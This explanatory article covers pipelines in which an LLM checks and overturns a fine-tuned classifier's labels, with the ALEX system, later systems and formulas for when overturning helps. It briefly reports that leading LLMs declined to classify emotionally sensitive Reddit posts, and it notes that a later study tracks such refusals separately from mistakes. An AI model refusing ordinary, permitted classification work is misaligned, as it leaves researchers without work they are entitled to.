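# Using a large language model to check and correct a fine-tuned classifier's labels: when LLM verifiers can be trusted

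## What is an LLM label verifier, and why put one behind a trained classifier?

An LLM label verifier is a large language model (LLM) that judges whether a label assigned to a text by something else, usually a fine-tuned classifier, is right. A fine-tuned classifier is a model, usually a small one, that its developers trained on labelled examples to sort texts into a fixed set of categories. Companies use such classifiers to route customers' messages, and researchers use them to code news articles or find health reports on social media. Classifiers make mistakes, and checking every label by hand would cancel most of the savings, so an LLM checks them instead. It gets the text, the predicted label, the labelling rules and a few examples, and it accepts or rejects the label, typically with a reason. A rejected label is called a flag. A person may then review the flags, or the software may overturn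 the classifier's labels, which means replacing them because the verifier rejected them.

Suppose a project wants to collect Reddit posts by people diagnosed with social anxiety. It labels each post *diagnosed* or *not diagnosed*, and its written rule is to count only authors who explicitly report a diagnosis. One invented post reads, "I've been told I may have social anxiety." This post is hard to label because the author doesn't say who told them. If the project's experts settle on *not diagnosed*, that becomes the gold label, which is the label treated as correct when measuring accuracy.

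### How the two models arrive at a label

Most fine-tuned classifiers descend from BERT, a 2018 language model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how developers first train the model to fill in hidden words in unlabelled text, then add a small task-specific layer and train on labelled examples. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which appear in many of the comparisons below, are later models of the same type.

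To label the invented post, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special marker in front and runs the sequence through the network. The network's output for the marker is a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole post. The final layer turns this list into one score per label, *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

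*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Scores of 1.2 for *diagnosed* and 0.3 for *not diagnosed* give probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. The classifier outputs the more likely label, *diagnosed*, and that label's probability, 0.71, is the classifier confidence. In this case the label is wrong. If the post had been in the training data, the training procedure would have computed a loss of −ln 0.29, about 1.24, and adjusted the weights slightly to make *not diagnosed* more likely. After thousands of such corrections, the weights reflect how the annotators labelled, including habits that nobody wrote down.

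An LLM needs none of this task-specific training. It is a far larger model that generates text, and users steer it through the prompt. A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains only instructions and few-shot if it also includes a few worked examples. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) describes a detailed prompt for finding sentences in Austrian climate news that stress threats. The prompt contained a role description, a taxonomy of speech acts, a definition of threat framing, nine rules for inclusion and three for exclusion, four positive and four negative examples with explanations, the full article and the target sentence. The LLM had to give a short reason, then a yes or no, then a confidence score. Putting the reasoning before the answer is known as chain of thought.

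### Four jobs for the LLM

With the invented post and its label in hand, a developer can ask an LLM for quite different things:

- Label from scratch: is this post *diagnosed* or *not diagnosed*? The LLM never sees the classifier's output.
- Verify: the classifier chose *diagnosed*; is that right?
- Choose among candidates: here are the classifier's likeliest labels; which one fits?
- Explain: what in the post supports *diagnosed*?

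With only two labels, the first three are nearly the same, since rejecting *diagnosed* leaves a single alternative. They differ more when there are many labels. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, describes a company whose classifier sorts customer requests into about 250 intents (what the customer wants). A "no" leaves about 249 possibilities, so the company separates a yes/no check of the top label from a task in which the annotator picks from the classifier's top five. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, had earlier given LLMs the same kind of choice as a multiple-choice question. Explaining differs from the others because an LLM can argue fluently for a wrong label as well as for a right one. The ALEX system of Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced and Explainable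 Social Media Analysis for Public Health*, has the LLM give a verdict and an explanation together.

Verifying a classifier's label also differs from self-verification, where the same model produces and judges the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs have some ability to self-verify. But a verifier behind a BERT-type classifier is a different model, with different training, and uses different information, so a good score on one kind of checking is weak evidence about the other.

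### Four outcomes of a verdict

The label is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Here are made-up counts for 1,000 posts, with a classifier that is right on 900:

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is wrong | 60 (wrong label caught) | 40 (missed error) | 100 |
| Label is right | 90 (false alarm) | 810 (right label kept) | 900 |
| Total | 150 flags | 850 | 1,000 |

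Recall is the share of target items that a system finds. A verifier's targets are wrong labels, and this one finds 60 of 100, so its recall, or catch rate, is 60%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets. Here, 60 of the 150 flagged labels are wrong, so the flag precision is 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels that the verifier flags, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. False alarms outnumber catches even at that rate because there are nine times as many correct labels as wrong ones. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.48 here. When the two differ, F1 is closer to the lower one, so a verifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

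The same measures apply to the classifier, but its positives are posts by diagnosed people, while the verifier's positives are wrong labels. This makes "false positive" ambiguous. If the classifier labels the invented post *diagnosed*, the post is a false positive for the classifier. If the verifier then rejects that label, the same post is a true positive for the verifier. A false positive for the verifier is a correct label that it rejects. The terms "missed error" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion. For tasks with several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the results to get macro-F1.

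An LLM verifier sometimes refuses to give a verdict, and a refusal belongs in none of the four cells. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a comparison of models on posts about anxiety, tracks refusals separately from mistakes because earlier work had found that leading LLMs declined to classify emotionally sensitive Reddit posts.

### Why combine them

The most obvious reason to keep the classifier is that it costs less to run. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, estimated that a million requests on four standard benchmarks would cost $5 to $33 with BERT-type models and $192 to $2,702 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier is also faster. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per request for RoBERTa on local hardware and 981 milliseconds for Claude Haiku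 4.5 over the internet.

These savings hold only if the LLM checks a fraction of the texts. Checking every label costs roughly as much as having an LLM label everything from scratch, so the only reasons to use both models would then be better accuracy or the explanations.

An LLM verifier could improve accuracy because it works from different information than the classifier. In the climate-news study of Adam and colleagues, the threat classifier was trained on 4,139 labelled sentences, while the LLM's prompt had room for eight. But the LLM was given the coding rules and the whole article, while the classifier was given only the target sentence and the one before it. In social media research, Jiang and colleagues cut the input to their BERT-type models at 512 tokens for the large versions and 128 for the base ones, so a diagnosis mentioned late in a long post could be cut off.

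There is some direct evidence that combining a classifier with an LLM gives better labels than using either alone. *LabelFusion* (Schlee, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to combine RoBERTa's internal representation of a news article with the labels from GPT-5-nano, a small LLM. With the full training set of 5,842 documents, the combination reached a macro-F1 of 96.0, against 94.6 for RoBERTa alone and 93.9 for the LLM alone. However, the network learned from labelled data how much weight to give each input, which a rule that lets the LLM overrule the classifier whenever they disagree does not do.

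### Do fine-tuned classifiers still beat prompted LLMs?

How far to trust such a rule depends on which model labels more accurately. In a two-label task, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so the one with the higher overall accuracy is right in most of the disagreements. A verifier is also given the classifier's label, which may change its answer, but its accuracy without that label is a sensible starting point, and recent studies have measured it extensively.

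A fine-tuned classifier still usually beats a prompted model if it was trained on enough labels from the same task. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" that takes a written question with fixed options and returns a probability for each. Using only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labels. These results probably understate what a leading LLM could do, because the sample leans towards hard cases and Jev is not the strongest prompted model. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found that Jev did worse than the best LLM on 14 of 15 tasks.

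Ordinary LLMs are also usually less accurate than trained classifiers, though the gap is sometimes smaller. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) compared open LLMs of up to 31 billion parameters with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which had the highest accuracy on most tasks. The table shows some of their results alongside those of other studies, with the best prompted LLM in each.

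| Task and measure | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted LLM | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 banking intents, accuracy | DeBERTa 95.0 | Qwen3.6-27B 82.5 | Rafe and Das |
| Six emotions in Reddit comments, accuracy | DeBERTa 75.6 | Qwen3.6-27B 60.6 | Rafe and Das |
| Air-travel intents, accuracy | RoBERTa 95.9 | Claude Haiku 4.5 84.1 | Rodrigues and Vas |
| 150 assistant intents, accuracy | RoBERTa 89.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 88.5 | Rodrigues and Vas |
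| Threat framing in climate news, F1 | German BERT 83 | Llama 4 Maverick 78 | Adam and colleagues |
| News topics, macro-F1 | RoBERTa 94.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Film reviews, macro-F1 | RoBERTa 94.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.5 | Valdes Gonzalez |

Many of these LLMs are small or a generation old, and most were given no examples in the prompt, though a verifier's prompt would normally include some. Adding examples does not reliably close the gap with fine-tuned classifiers. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, examples raised Claude's score by 2.6 points on short film-review phrases but lowered it by almost a point on news topics. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), two fine-tuned language models of 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters beat even a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at marking grammar points in text.

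The strongest evidence for the LLMs comes from Ibrahim and Zaki, who ran 19 of them zero-shot, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared their scores with fine-tuned RoBERTa results from 2023. The best LLM led by more than 20 points on detecting whether a word had changed meaning (84.9 against 62.3) but trailed by 40 on empathy in peer-support conversations (31.4 against 71.6). Some of the LLMs' wins mean little. On a dialect task, the fine-tuned model scored 3.0, below the 3.3 expected from random guessing, so it had evidently learned nothing. Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the scores also inflates the LLMs' results.

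When labels are scarce, an LLM can outperform a fine-tuned classifier. In tests by Schlee and colleagues, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of only 37.2 with 292 training documents, against 93.0 for GPT-5-nano, and did not pull ahead until it had about 4,700. The number of labels a classifier needs to overtake an LLM varies widely between tasks. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that a DeBERTa overtook Jev after 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but never clearly did so on the 150 assistant intents. Rafe and Das found DeBERTa four points ahead of Jev on that same dataset. The results probably differ because Iqbal and colleagues offered a short list of options that always contained the right one, which is much closer to choosing among candidates than to labelling from scratch.

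LLMs also do better on texts that fit none of the labels. Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, while RoBERTa recognised 58.1%. When they replaced the intents with a new set, Claude scored 93.9% and RoBERTa scored zero, because RoBERTa can only output labels it was trained on.

Prompted models can fall short when a label's name does not convey the convention annotators followed. Šuppa and Kopčan judged this to be the main cause in 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev trailed. In one hate-speech dataset, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels. Stating such conventions in the prompt raised scores by a modest 2.5 points on average, so either the explanation is incomplete or the conventions are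 hard to put into a sentence.

This is a problem for a verifier, which relies mostly on the written rules. Suppose the annotators of the anxiety project had agreed, without writing it down, to count "I've been told" as a diagnosis. The gold label for the invented post would then be *diagnosed*, and the classifier would have learned this convention from their labels. A verifier applying the written rule literally would reject the correct label and give a sensible explanation for doing so.

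## How does an LLM check and overturn a label, step by step?

ALEX, which Jiang and colleagues built at the University of Queensland in 2023, is an early example of a system that uses an LLM to check a fine-tuned classifier's labels. Its published description is detailed enough to follow one label through every step. The verifier was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the LLMs of 2026. That weakness probably caused some of ALEX's failures, but others have recurred in later systems.

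The team built ALEX for a competition on mining social media for health information, which had five tasks and 29 registered teams, according to Klein, Banda and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the 8th Social Media Mining for Health Applications (#SMM4H) Shared Tasks*. ALEX entered three of the tasks:

- find tweets whose authors report a COVID-19 diagnosis;
- sort tweets that mention a therapy by the author's sentiment towards it (negative, neutral or positive);
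- find Reddit posts whose authors report a diagnosis of social anxiety, which is also the job of the invented anxiety project.

### Training the classifier

The datasets were lopsided. For example, about 70% of the therapy tweets were neutral. A classifier trained on data like this can look accurate while missing the rarer label that researchers care about. XLNet-Large, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues compared, got 64% of the COVID tweets right but found no diagnoses.

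To counter this, they generated altered copies of posts with the rarer label, using a tool called TextAttack, and then duplicated or dropped posts until every label had the same number of examples. They also weighted the loss so that some mistakes cost more than others:

ℓ = −(1/*n*) Σ [λ*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *n* is the number of posts, *y* is 1 if a post's gold label is *diagnosed* and 0 if it isn't, and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to *diagnosed*. The weight λ was 2 in both diagnosis tasks, so a diagnosed post with *p* = 0.29 has a loss of 2.48 instead of 1.24.

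They applied this training to BERT-type models that already suited the material: CT-BERT, which had been trained further on COVID tweets, and BERTweet-Large, which had been trained on English tweets. Before any LLM was involved, the training raised F1 over ordinary fine-tuning by 1.9 points on the COVID task, 0.6 on therapy sentiment and 1.2 on social anxiety.

The extra weight also makes the classifier more likely to output *diagnosed*, so more of its mistakes should be on posts like the invented one, "I've been told I may have social anxiety", whose author hasn't quite reported a diagnosis. These are the mistakes that ALEX's LLM step can remove.

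### From the post to a verdict

Once the classifier has chosen a label, ALEX attaches it to the text as a number, with 1 for *diagnosed* and 0 for *not diagnosed*. The invented post goes to GPT-3.5 with "Label: 1" after it, at the end of a prompt with these parts:

- a role and a task, which is to decide whether the label at the end is true or false under the rules;
- the competition's labelling rules, the first of which counts users who explicitly report a diagnosis;
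- a few examples that the team wrote by hand, each with a post, a label, a verdict and a reason;
- the form of the answer: True or False, with step-by-step reasoning in at most 30 words;
- an instruction for doubtful cases.

In one of the handwritten examples, a user posts that he has had social anxiety disorder, but the label is 0. The answer given in the example is False, because the label should be 1. The verdict comes before the reasoning in these examples, so GPT-3.5 uses the 30 words to defend an answer it has already given.

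Jiang and colleagues instruct GPT-3.5 to "return True for most uncertain cases and be careful to return False". This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. The anxiety classifier was right on about 88% of posts, so even in an uncertain case its label is more likely to be right than wrong, and overturning it would usually introduce an error. The instruction also means that GPT-3.5 misses more of the classifier's errors. Jiang and colleagues report no test of the prompt without it, so the size of both effects is unknown.

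The instruction also conflicts with the paper's description of the method, in which GPT-3.5 returns False if it finds no compelling evidence for the label. This conflict matters for the invented post because its author gives no clear evidence of a diagnosis and none against it. If GPT-3.5 follows the description, it should reject the label, which would be correct under the project's rule. If it follows the prompt, it should probably accept the label, leaving the error uncorrected.

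### From a verdict to a new label

If the verdict is True, the classifier's label stands. If it is False, Jiang and colleagues offer two options. When there are few rejections, a person can read GPT-3.5's reasons and change the label if the evidence is convincing. When there are many, the software overturns the labels automatically, which is the option they used in their experiments.

In the diagnosis tasks, a rejected 1 becomes 0. The therapy task has three labels, so a True or False verdict doesn't identify the right one. ALEX replaces every rejected label in that task with the most common one, neutral. If the classifier labels a positive tweet negative and GPT-3.5 correctly rejects the label, the tweet becomes neutral, which is also wrong, so accuracy doesn't change.

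ALEX also checks only one label per task. In the two diagnosis tasks, GPT-3.5 saw only the posts that the classifier had labelled 1, so it could remove *diagnosed* labels but never add one. It could therefore raise precision on that label but not recall. In the therapy task, it saw only the posts labelled 0, the negative class.

### What the LLM step changed

The table shows results on the validation sets, labelled posts kept out of training. "Before" means after balanced training but before the LLM step. F1 is for the *diagnosed* label in the diagnosis tasks and the *neutral* label in the therapy task. The change in posts is the change in accuracy multiplied by the size of the validation set.

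| Task | Posts | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net change in correct posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID diagnosis | 400 | 94.97 | 93.24 | 96.71 | 95.11 | about −6 |
| Therapy sentiment | 753 | 86.17 | 89.13 | 74.34 | 77.84 | about +26 |
| Social anxiety | 680 | 86.64 | 88.17 | 87.94 | 89.84 | about +13 |

The LLM step helped on two tasks and hurt on one, but all three results depend on only a few dozen posts. Jiang and colleagues used the same validation posts to choose which labels GPT-3.5 should check and to decide whether to keep the step, which tends to inflate the final scores.

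A net change hides how many labels the system overturned. Thirteen more correct posts could mean 13 good corrections and no bad ones, or 40 good and 27 bad. F1 and accuracy together allow a rough estimate. If *E* is the number of errors and *TP* the number of correctly labelled *diagnosed* posts, then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*)

On the anxiety task, *E* falls from 82 to 69, and solving for *TP* gives about 266 before the LLM step and 258 after. So GPT-3.5 overturned roughly 21 wrong labels and 8 correct ones, which makes its flag precision a little over 70%.

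This estimate may be unreliable, because the same calculation gives an impossible result on the COVID task. *TP* appears to rise from 124 to 135, although the LLM step could only remove *diagnosed* labels. The COVID accuracies also don't correspond to whole numbers of posts out of 400. The published figures may be averages over several runs, or the two rows may come from different runs.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the COVID loss to the classifier's high quality. Its F1 was about 95, so GPT-3.5 had few false positives to find, and overturning nearly any label it checked would introduce an error. In a two-label task, overturning raises accuracy only if more than half of the labels the LLM flags are actually wrong, which is hard to achieve when errors are so rare. They dropped the LLM step for this task, so the COVID score of 94.97 they list for ALEX in their main comparison comes from the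 fine-tuned classifier alone.

The therapy result is the largest gain and also the hardest to attribute to GPT-3.5. ALEX's F1 on negative tweets was only 41.5 on the competition's test set. Since most tweets are neutral, a rule that changed every negative label to neutral, without an LLM, might also have raised accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison. An LLM's ability to read longer text can't explain the gain either, because the longest therapy tweet has a listed length of 100, well within BERTweet-Large's limit. Only the Reddit posts, with a maximum of 2,000, were long enough for that ability to matter.

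The competition also tested the systems on posts whose labels the teams couldn't see. *UQ at #SMM4H 2023* (Jiang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores of 94.3 on the COVID task (again without the LLM step), 77.84 on therapy sentiment and 87.15 on social anxiety. The last two scores won their tasks. The runner-up in the anxiety task scored 84.2, about 3 points lower. That margin is twice what the LLM step had added on the validation set, so ALEX might well have won without GPT-3.5. The runner-up in the therapy task scored 75.2, and ALEX may have needed the LLM step to win there.

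The therapy test score of 77.84 matches the validation accuracy in the table to two decimals. The two can be compared because the therapy task's F1 is micro-averaged over all three labels, which makes it equal to accuracy. The match could be a coincidence, but if a test score was included in the validation results by mistake, the gain of 26 posts comes from comparing results on two different sets of tweets.

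### Checking every label

Jiang and colleagues also sent all the classifier's labels to GPT-3.5, and the results were worse on every task than with no LLM.

| Task | F1, no LLM | F1, one predicted class checked | F1, every label checked | Net change in correct posts, every label checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID diagnosis | 94.97 | 93.24 | 87.76 | about −30 |
| Therapy sentiment | 86.17 | 89.13 | 75.89 | about −18 |
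| Social anxiety | 86.64 | 88.17 | 79.11 | about −45 |

The last column again compares accuracy with that of the classifier alone. On the anxiety task, the same LLM now reduced the number of correctly labeled posts by 45, after increasing it by 13 earlier.

Jiang and colleagues traced the damage in the diagnosis tasks to GPT-3.5's tendency to treat posts as positive whatever they contained. This does little harm among posts that the classifier has labelled *diagnosed*, since it mostly leads GPT-3.5 to accept those labels. But it also leads GPT-3.5 to reject *not diagnosed* labels, most of which were right. For example, a post about dreading parties that never mentions a doctor could easily be relabelled *diagnosed*.

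Checking only one predicted class keeps a biased verifier away from the labels where its bias does the most damage. A verifier that was too reluctant to call posts positive would have to check the other class. A developer has to use labelled data to find out which class to check, as Jiang and colleagues did.

GPT-3.5 also made a fine-tuned model's output worse in a related task, biomedical entity recognition, which means marking the names of things such as proteins or diseases in a text and giving each a type. In *VerifiNER*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to re-examine the entities that a fine-tuned model called ConNER had marked. F1 fell from 83.9 to 73.4 on one dataset and from 90.3 to 86.3 on another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not restore either score. A more elaborate procedure, in which GPT-3.5 had to ground its revisions in a medical knowledge base, raised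 the scores to 85.0 and 93.2.

### A bad prompt and a broken comparison

Flipping labels automatically also means that any misunderstanding of the prompt directly affects the labels. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor prompt that led GPT-3.5 to treat the task as regression, predicting a number instead of a class. Accuracy fell to 59.7% on the COVID task, 47.6% on therapy sentiment and 61.8% on social anxiety, with roughly 150 to 200 fewer posts correctly labelled per task than with the classifier alone. Because the prompt was so poor, the test reveals little about how sensitive ALEX was to ordinary differences in wording, but it gives a rough idea of how much an unchecked correction step can reduce a good classifier's accuracy.

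Even with the proper prompt, GPT-3.5 sometimes interpreted the post correctly but gave the wrong verdict. In an example from the COVID task, a user reports being diagnosed with COVID, and the classifier has correctly assigned label 1. GPT-3.5's response stated that the label should be 1 and that the original label was 1, but concluded "1 = 1 is False". Because ALEX uses only the verdict, it would overturn the correct label.

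Jiang and colleagues suspected that earlier inputs were affecting GPT-3.5's answers to later ones. After a post that mentioned COVID with the wrong label 0, the model seemed more likely to answer False to the next post about COVID, whatever its label. They restricted the checks to a single predicted label partly to prevent this. They don't report how often the error occurred, so its share of the COVID loss is unknown.

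A developer could remove this failure without a better model. The LLM would only have to output its own label, and ordinary software would compare it with the classifier's. Sending each post in a separate request would stop earlier posts from influencing later ones.

### Later systems with the same design

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use an LLM to check another model's labels. Most of their verifiers are small or older LLMs, much weaker than the strongest of 2026, so these systems are better evidence about the design than about how well the best verifier now available would perform in it.

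Some systems leave the comparison to software instead of the LLM. *HIRA* (2026), a system for classifying documents in regulated industries, first retrieves similar documents that already have labels. An LLM then outputs a label, a confidence level and a justification. The software accepts this label only if at least one of the retrieved documents has it and the confidence is high enough. It sends every other case to a person. One of the two methods that Tsymbalov tested for customer requests also drops the written justification. The LLM outputs a single token, and the software uses that token's probability to decide whether to accept the label or pass it to a person. The LLM can still be wrong in either design, but it can't agree with a label and overturn it in the same answer.

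Checking only the predicted positives is also still in use. Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, searched nearly 15 million posts on Truth Social for election rumours. A fine-tuned RoBERTa and a keyword filter flagged about 6.8% of the posts as suspicious, and only those went to GPT-4o mini. It judged whether each post was a rumour from a given list, and a second query then checked whether it was certain. When there is doubt, ALEX's prompt favours keeping the classifier's label, whereas this one favours dropping it. That suits a project where missing a vague post matters less than wrongly calling it a rumour.

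The second query didn't remove all the borderline cases. A human annotator checked 250 posts that the system had labelled as rumours and disagreed with 27 of the labels, mostly on posts that cast general doubt on elections without making a specific false claim. This check covered the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the LLM contributed.

The same study illustrates how checking only one class can leave errors undetected in the other. The annotator found no rumours among 250 posts labelled as non-rumours, and Casanova and Alvarez conclude that the system missed none. But a sample of that size can't rule out that up to about 1.2% of the posts labelled as non-rumours are rumours. The rumours that the system found make up only 0.66% of posts, so it could have missed more than it caught.

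*AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) describes a similar one-way filter. An LLM rereads each dataset mention that another model has extracted from a research paper, marks it keep or remove, and gives a reason. The mentions it keeps become training data, so a mistaken removal can affect the next version of the model as well as the current output.

The system most similar to ALEX recognises symptoms of depression in Reddit posts (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026, *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*). A small fine-tuned model reads a sentence and proposes one of nine symptoms. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then gets the sentence, the surrounding post, the proposed symptom and its clinical definition, and decides whether the symptom is present. If it decides the symptom is absent,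 the label becomes "no symptom". Unlike ALEX's verifier, the DeepSeek model was fine-tuned for this task.

To test the verifier separately, Li and colleagues gave it 324 sentences, each paired with the symptom that the annotators had considered. The annotators had judged the symptom present in 244 of them and absent in 80. In one representative run, the verifier rejected 29 of the 80 wrong labels (a catch rate of 36%) and 20 of the 244 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 8%), which gives a flag precision of 59%. With fine-tuning, definitions and a built-in self-check, the verifier was right about 253 sentences, nine more than if it had accepted every label.

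Without fine-tuning, the LLM verifiers did not improve accuracy. Accepting every label gives an accuracy of 75.3%. DeepSeek with only a prompt reached between 71.0% and 74.1%, depending on whether the prompt included examples, because it rejected too many symptoms that were present. MedGemma, a small medical LLM, instead accepted nearly every label and reached 74.7%. Three years after ALEX, a prompted verifier that checked every label and overturned whatever it rejected could still do worse than no verifier.

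A smaller result in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (Wang, 2026) fits this pattern, although it concerns self-verification. Wang asked Gemma 4, an open LLM from 2026, to confirm each name or date it had found in a tweet, and deleted those it rejected. Deleting incorrect entries raised precision, but deleting correct ones lowered recall from 71.7 to 70.2, and the two effects almost cancelled out, so F1 changed by only 0.03 points.

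Li and colleagues' system also has ALEX's problem with replacement labels, which comes from asking a yes-or-no question and wouldn't be fixed by a stronger model. If the small model proposes fatigue for a sentence about suicidal thoughts, the verifier can reject that label, but the sentence is then labeled "no symptom". The full two-stage system reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the same DeepSeek model fine-tuned to choose the label directly, but the test set was too small to establish that the difference is real.

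Lee, Pham and Uzuner (2025), in *MNLP at PerAnsSumm*, avoid the problem by letting the second step name a new label. Their system sorts snippets of online health advice into five categories. An LLM, rather than a fine-tuned classifier, assigns the first label and marks it as confident or not. If the label is doubtful, a second prompt gives the LLM that label and two similar examples from the training data, and the LLM returns a final category. For example, the second step changed the label of a snippet about whether people taking antibiotics are still contagious from "cause" to "information". It ran on only 21 of 1,039 snippets, so it could have changed at most about 2% of the labels. Lee and colleagues report a larger improvement than that over a single prompt on several measures, so most of the improvement probably came from their other changes to the prompts.

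## When does overturning labels raise accuracy?

Overturning raises accuracy when it repairs more wrong labels than it ruins right ones. Four numbers settle which happens:

- *e*, the classifier's error rate;
- *s*, the verifier's catch rate;
- *f*, its false-alarm rate;
- *c*, the chance that the replacement is right when the rejected label was wrong.

Wrong labels are a share *e* of the total. The verifier rejects *s* of them, and the software puts the right label in place of *c* of those, which adds *e·s·c* to accuracy. Right labels are a share 1 − *e*. The verifier rejects *f* of them, and any replacement for a right label is wrong, which takes away (1 − *e*)·*f*. So the change in accuracy is

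Δ = *e·s·c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

With two labels, *c* is always 1, and overturning flagged labels raises accuracy only if flag precision is above 50%. The made-up verifier with 60 catches and 90 false alarms per 1,000 posts has a flag precision of 40%, so overturning its flags would lower accuracy from 90% to 87%.

### One verifier, two classifiers

Suppose a verifier rejects half of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones (*s* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05). The table shows the effect on 1,000 labels from each of two classifiers in a two-label task.

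| | Classifier with 13% errors | Classifier with 3% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels repaired | 65 | 15 |
| Right labels ruined | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| Flag precision | 60% | 24% |
| Change in accuracy | +2.15 points | −3.35 points |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but the better classifier leaves it fewer errors to catch and more correct labels to wrongly overturn. Because of this base-rate effect, a verifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate alone don't determine whether overturning labels will help.

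Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even error rate. For two labels,

*e* / (1 − *e*) = *f* / *s*

Here *f*/*s* is 0.1, so *e* is 1/11, or 9.1%. This verifier is ten times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one, so overturning the labels it rejects raises accuracy only if right labels outnumber wrong ones by less than ten to one.

For any reasonably accurate classifier, a verifier's false-alarm rate affects accuracy more than its catch rate. At 3% error, there are about 32 right labels for every wrong one, so cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises accuracy about as much as increasing the catch rate by 32 points. Even a verifier that caught every error would need a false-alarm rate below 3.1% to raise accuracy.

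In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), LLMs revised their own answers to BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected 21% and changed 1.4%. Llama's accuracy fell by 1.1 points because its original error rate, 10.7%, was below the 13.5% at which revision would break even. Olmo's accuracy rose by 1.7 points because its original error rate, 14.2%, was above its break-even rate of 6.4%.

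The *e* in the formula is the error rate among the labels that the verifier checks. A classifier with 3% errors overall might be wrong on 15 of the 100 posts it labels *diagnosed*. If the verifier in the table checked only those 100, it would correct 7.5 labels and ruin 4.25, a small net gain instead of a large loss.

### More than two labels

With more labels, *c* falls below 1 and the bar rises. If a share *q* of the flagged labels are wrong, overturning repairs *q·c* of them and ruins 1 − *q*, so it pays only when

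*q* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

| Chance that the replacement is right | Flag precision needed | Break-even error rate (*s* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 16.7% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 23.1% |

The verifier that added 2.15 points to the weaker classifier would cost it 1.1 points if only half of the replacements were right.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five LLMs on four-option questions and told them which of their answers were wrong. Picking at random from the other three options would give a *c* of one third. How often the LLMs found the right option varied across models, so even perfect error detection doesn't guarantee a good *c*.

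With the 250 customer intents in Tsymbalov's study, a random replacement for a wrong label would be right about once in 249 tries, and flag precision would have to exceed 99.6% for overturning to raise accuracy. A system with that many labels needs a better source of replacements, such as the classifier's second choice or a new label from the LLM. ALEX used the most common label as the replacement in its therapy task. Its *c* is the share of correctly rejected *negative* tweets that were in fact neutral. Jiang and colleagues don't report that share.

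### When the goal is a higher F1

For many projects, F1 on one label matters more than accuracy. ALEX's diagnosis tasks were scored this way, and ALEX overturned only *diagnosed* labels. The condition for raising F1 differs from the condition for raising accuracy.

As before, F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *E*), where *TP* is the number of correct *diagnosed* labels and *E* the number of errors. Call the denominator *D*. It equals the number of posts labelled *diagnosed* plus the number whose authors really are diagnosed. Now overturn *n* of the *diagnosed* labels, a share *q* of them wrong. *D* falls by *n*, and *TP* falls by the (1 − *q*)*n* labels that were right:

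new F1 = (2*TP* − 2(1 − *q*)*n*) / (*D* − *n*)

A fraction rises if the part removed has a lower ratio than the whole. The ratio of the part removed is 2(1 − *q*), so F1 rises when 2(1 − *q*) is less than the old F1, that is, when

*q* > 1 − F1/2

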